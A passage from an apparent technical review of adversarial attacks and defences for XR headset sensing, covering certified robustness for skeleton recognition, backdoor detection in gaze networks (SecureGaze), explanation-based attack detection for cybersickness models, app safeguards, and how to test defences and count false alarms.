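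With 1,000 noisy copies per decision, HCN had a guaranteed accuracy of about 50% against perturbations with a length of up to 0.5. The average attack designed to cause any wrong label was within that limit, with a length of 0.24 to 0.40. If the coordinates are in metres, a perturbation of length 0.5 could shift 25 joints by 1.3 cm each in all 60 frames of a recording. The guarantee reduced ordinary accuracy by 10% to 20% and required a network trained with the same noise.

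The plug-in version, which needs less computation, lacks this guarantee. It uses noise of 0.01 or 0.02, and even if all 1,000 copies agreed at 0.02, $R$ would be only about 0.055. The evidence that the plug-in works therefore comes from testing it against the attacks that Zheng and colleagues tried.

### Finding a backdoor in a gaze network

SecureGaze checks a gaze network for backdoors before it is used, so it adds no delay for the wearer. It searches for a small change to face images that makes the estimated gaze directions cluster. Without limits, this search would blur the eyes, because gaze estimates depend on them most. Du and colleagues therefore restrict changes in the most sensitive areas so that the search can find a trigger elsewhere. If the change it finds is unusually small, SecureGaze reports a backdoor.

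Du and colleagues tested SecureGaze on 200 networks with backdoors and 40 clean ones. Its average accuracy was 92.5% on MPIIFaceGaze and 94.5% on GazeCapture. It missed one of the 200 backdoors, but wrongly flagged five of the 40 clean networks. At these rates, if one in 100 downloaded networks had a backdoor, only about 7% of flagged networks would have one.

A false alarm wastes little time, because repairing the network takes 100 seconds after the 12-minute search. The repair trains the network on clean images with the discovered pattern added, labelled with the correct gaze directions. With the trigger present, repaired networks were wrong by 2.5° to 4.1°, compared with 9.6° to 20° before the repair. The repair also stopped the physical trigger, white tape, from controlling the estimates. When four people wore the tape, a repaired network's estimates were 7.6° to 16.6° from the attacker's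 target.

The results depend on the settings. Reducing the weight of one term in the search from 800 to 600 raised false alarms on MPIIFaceGaze from 3 to 11 out of 20. A developer using a different type of network would need several clean examples to choose the settings again.

Du and colleagues tested SecureGaze against an adaptive attack. SecureGaze relies partly on a pattern inside backdoored networks, so they trained backdoored networks with a penalty for showing that pattern. A strong penalty reduced SecureGaze's accuracy from 92.5% to 67.5%. If it still recognised 17 of the 20 clean networks, as before, it must have missed half of the backdoored ones. The penalty also weakened the attack, leaving the gaze estimates 10.8° from the attacker's target instead of 1.5°, and Du and colleagues judge the attack ineffective. But when the trigger was present, the estimates were still wrong by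 12.8° on average, far more than the 1.25° that can select the wrong button.

### Using explanations to detect an attack on sickness detection

Kundu and colleagues try to detect attacked sensor data from how much each input contributes to the cybersickness network's prediction. They calculate these contributions with SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. For example, if the network gives "high" sickness a probability of 0.7 and the average is 0.3, SHAP might assign 0.3 of the difference to eye position and 0.1 to head rotation. An attack can change these contributions even when the data looks normal. A second classifier, trained on labelled examples, uses the contributions to distinguish attacked data from normal data. It detected attacks with 90% accuracy on Simulation 2021 and 94% on Gameplay.

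The headset doesn't have enough computing power to calculate the contributions, so Kundu and colleagues do it in the cloud. This adds a network delay and sends eye-tracking data to a server. It also gives an attacker another place to interfere, and the researchers' threat model already includes an attacker who can break into the cloud.

The system discards flagged data, displays a warning and passes only the remaining data to the software that relieves sickness. Kundu and colleagues report that this restored the right relief in their roller-coaster study. But discarding false data doesn't reveal how sick the wearer is, so during a continuous attack the software would need a fallback, such as keeping the last trusted level. An attacker could also set off the detector on purpose so that the system discarded all the data.

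False alarms could also be a problem. If a detector with 90% accuracy made errors equally often on attacked and ordinary data, it would wrongly flag one ordinary prediction in ten. At one prediction per second, the wearer would see six false warnings a minute.

An adaptive attacker would try to fool the sickness network and the detector at once by penalising contributions that look unusual. Kundu and colleagues' attacks were designed to fool the sickness network, so the 90% and 94% are weak evidence of performance against an attack that also targets the explanations.

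### Safeguards in the app

An app can limit the harm from a wrong output, whatever caused it. The simplest safeguard is to ask for confirmation before a payment, a deletion or anything else that is hard to undo. This works best if the user confirms through a different sensor, for example by speaking or pressing a physical button, so that the same disturbance doesn't affect both inputs. Suppose an attack triggers a false pinch 30% of the time. If the app asks for a second pinch to confirm, and the attack triggers that one independently at the same rate, it gets both 9% of the time. If one long disturbance affects both pinches, the rate stays close to 30%.

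Confirming an action takes a second or two, and people who see confirmation prompts too often learn to approve everything. The prompts are also useless if the attacker controls the display, as with the imitation browser that Yang and colleagues built. Large payments would be safer if users confirmed them on their phones.

Limits on movement can stop an avatar or robot from making impossible movements. At 60 frames a second, a hand moving at 5 m/s travels 8.3 cm per frame, so software could reject a larger jump. The limit has to allow for fast games, and it wouldn't stop a slow attack. A false offset that grows to 9 cm over one second adds only 1.5 mm per frame, and in Jiang and colleagues' test, only two of ten people noticed an offset below 9 cm. Similarly, checks on bone length wouldn't catch the CIASA attack, which keeps bone lengths fixed.

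A robot needs stricter limits than an avatar. If a task requires a straight movement, the software can confine the arm to a narrow corridor and stop it at the edge. A corridor extending 10 cm to each side of the path would have stopped the average swerve of 62.6 cm in the robot trials early, but an error of 9 cm could still ruin delicate work.

A larger safety margin would take up much of the play area. The average overshoot in the walking test was about 0.6 m. A margin of that width at both ends of the test's 2.25 m zone would leave about 1.05 m for play, and people who overshot by more would still cross it.

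The headset should probably respond when tracking becomes uncertain. It can show the real room through its cameras, pause the game and ignore gestures until the position is reliable again. Other people could see the avatar fade or return to a neutral pose. A silent reset is a poor response because it causes snapback.

An attacker who knows about this response can trigger it repeatedly to interrupt someone's game, which is annoying but much less dangerous than a wall in the wrong place. But a sudden pause could be dangerous when a surgeon is operating a robot, so the safe response depends on the task.

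### A sound test of a defence

To test whether a defence protects the pinch that approves a payment, a developer should first specify whether the attacker knows the model's weights and the defence's thresholds, which data they can change, and how many attempts they get. The label "black-box" isn't precise enough. LatentStealth is described as black-box, for example, but its update formula needs a gradient that an estimator's outputs alone don't provide.

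The attack budget should be in physical units, such as millimetres of finger movement, or the area of a sleeve and its distance from the camera. A budget in coordinates without units can be ambiguous, as it was in the CIASA tests. For sound, the budget should include the distance and whether people in the room can hear the sound.

The developer should then repeat the attack with random noise of the same size, using the same channel and number of attempts. If the defence stops the attack but noise still makes the headset miss pinches, the problem may be ordinary unreliability, as it partly was in Mroczek and Kepski's tests.

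The adaptive attack has to target everything between the sensor and the command, including the defence. One way to write it is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb E_z\big[L(f(x+\delta,z),y)\big]-\lambda D(x+\delta)$$

where $f$ is the whole defended system, $z$ stands for any random choices it makes, $D$ is the detector's suspicion score, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding an alarm. Averaging over $z$ deals with added noise. If part of the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation or search with queries, as the OKS Attack does.

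A weak attack can make a bad defence look good, so the developer should also check the attack. Its success rate should rise towards 100% as the perturbation budget grows without limit. More attack steps shouldn't make the best result worse, and an attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one who transfers perturbations from another model. If any of these checks fails, the attack probably needs more work before its failure can count as evidence that the defence works.

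The test should count complete pinches, not frames. If a defence has an independent 99% chance of blocking each altered frame, and one wrong frame is enough to approve a payment, a two-second attack at 60 frames a second has about a 70% chance of getting at least one frame through. If the runtime smooths the hand position over several frames, the chance could be much lower. Measuring it requires a test of the whole sequence, including the recovery after lost tracking.

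The final test should use real headsets, with several units, software versions and wearers. It also needs many attempts, because an attack that fails all 20 times could still have a true success rate as high as about 17%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 370 failures in a row.

### False alarms per hour

A detector that wrongly reports an attack in only 0.1% of ordinary frames sounds accurate. But at 60 frames a second, it produces

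$$0.001\times 60\times 60=3.6$$

false alarms a minute, or 216 an hour. If a real attack occurred once in 1,000 hours of use, the wearer would see about 216,000 false alarms for each real attack. Nobody would leave such a warning switched on. To allow one false alarm every ten hours, the detector could be wrong in only one of about 2.2 million frames.

Requiring three suspicious frames in a row reduces false alarms much less than it would if errors in different frames were independent, because a hidden hand or a dark room affects many frames in succession. With independent errors, there would be about one false alarm in 4,600 hours. But if each false frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 216 false frames an hour form about 22 episodes, and about 17 of these last at least three frames. Requiring ten frames still leaves about eight false alarms an hour and gives the attacker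 a sixth of a second before the headset reacts.

Developers should measure false alarms per hour of ordinary use, as well as how long it takes to detect an attack. Test recordings should include fast games, dim rooms and hands that cover each other, since these are likely to cause most errors. To show that false alarms occur less than once every ten hours, a developer would need about 37 hours of such recordings with no false alarms.
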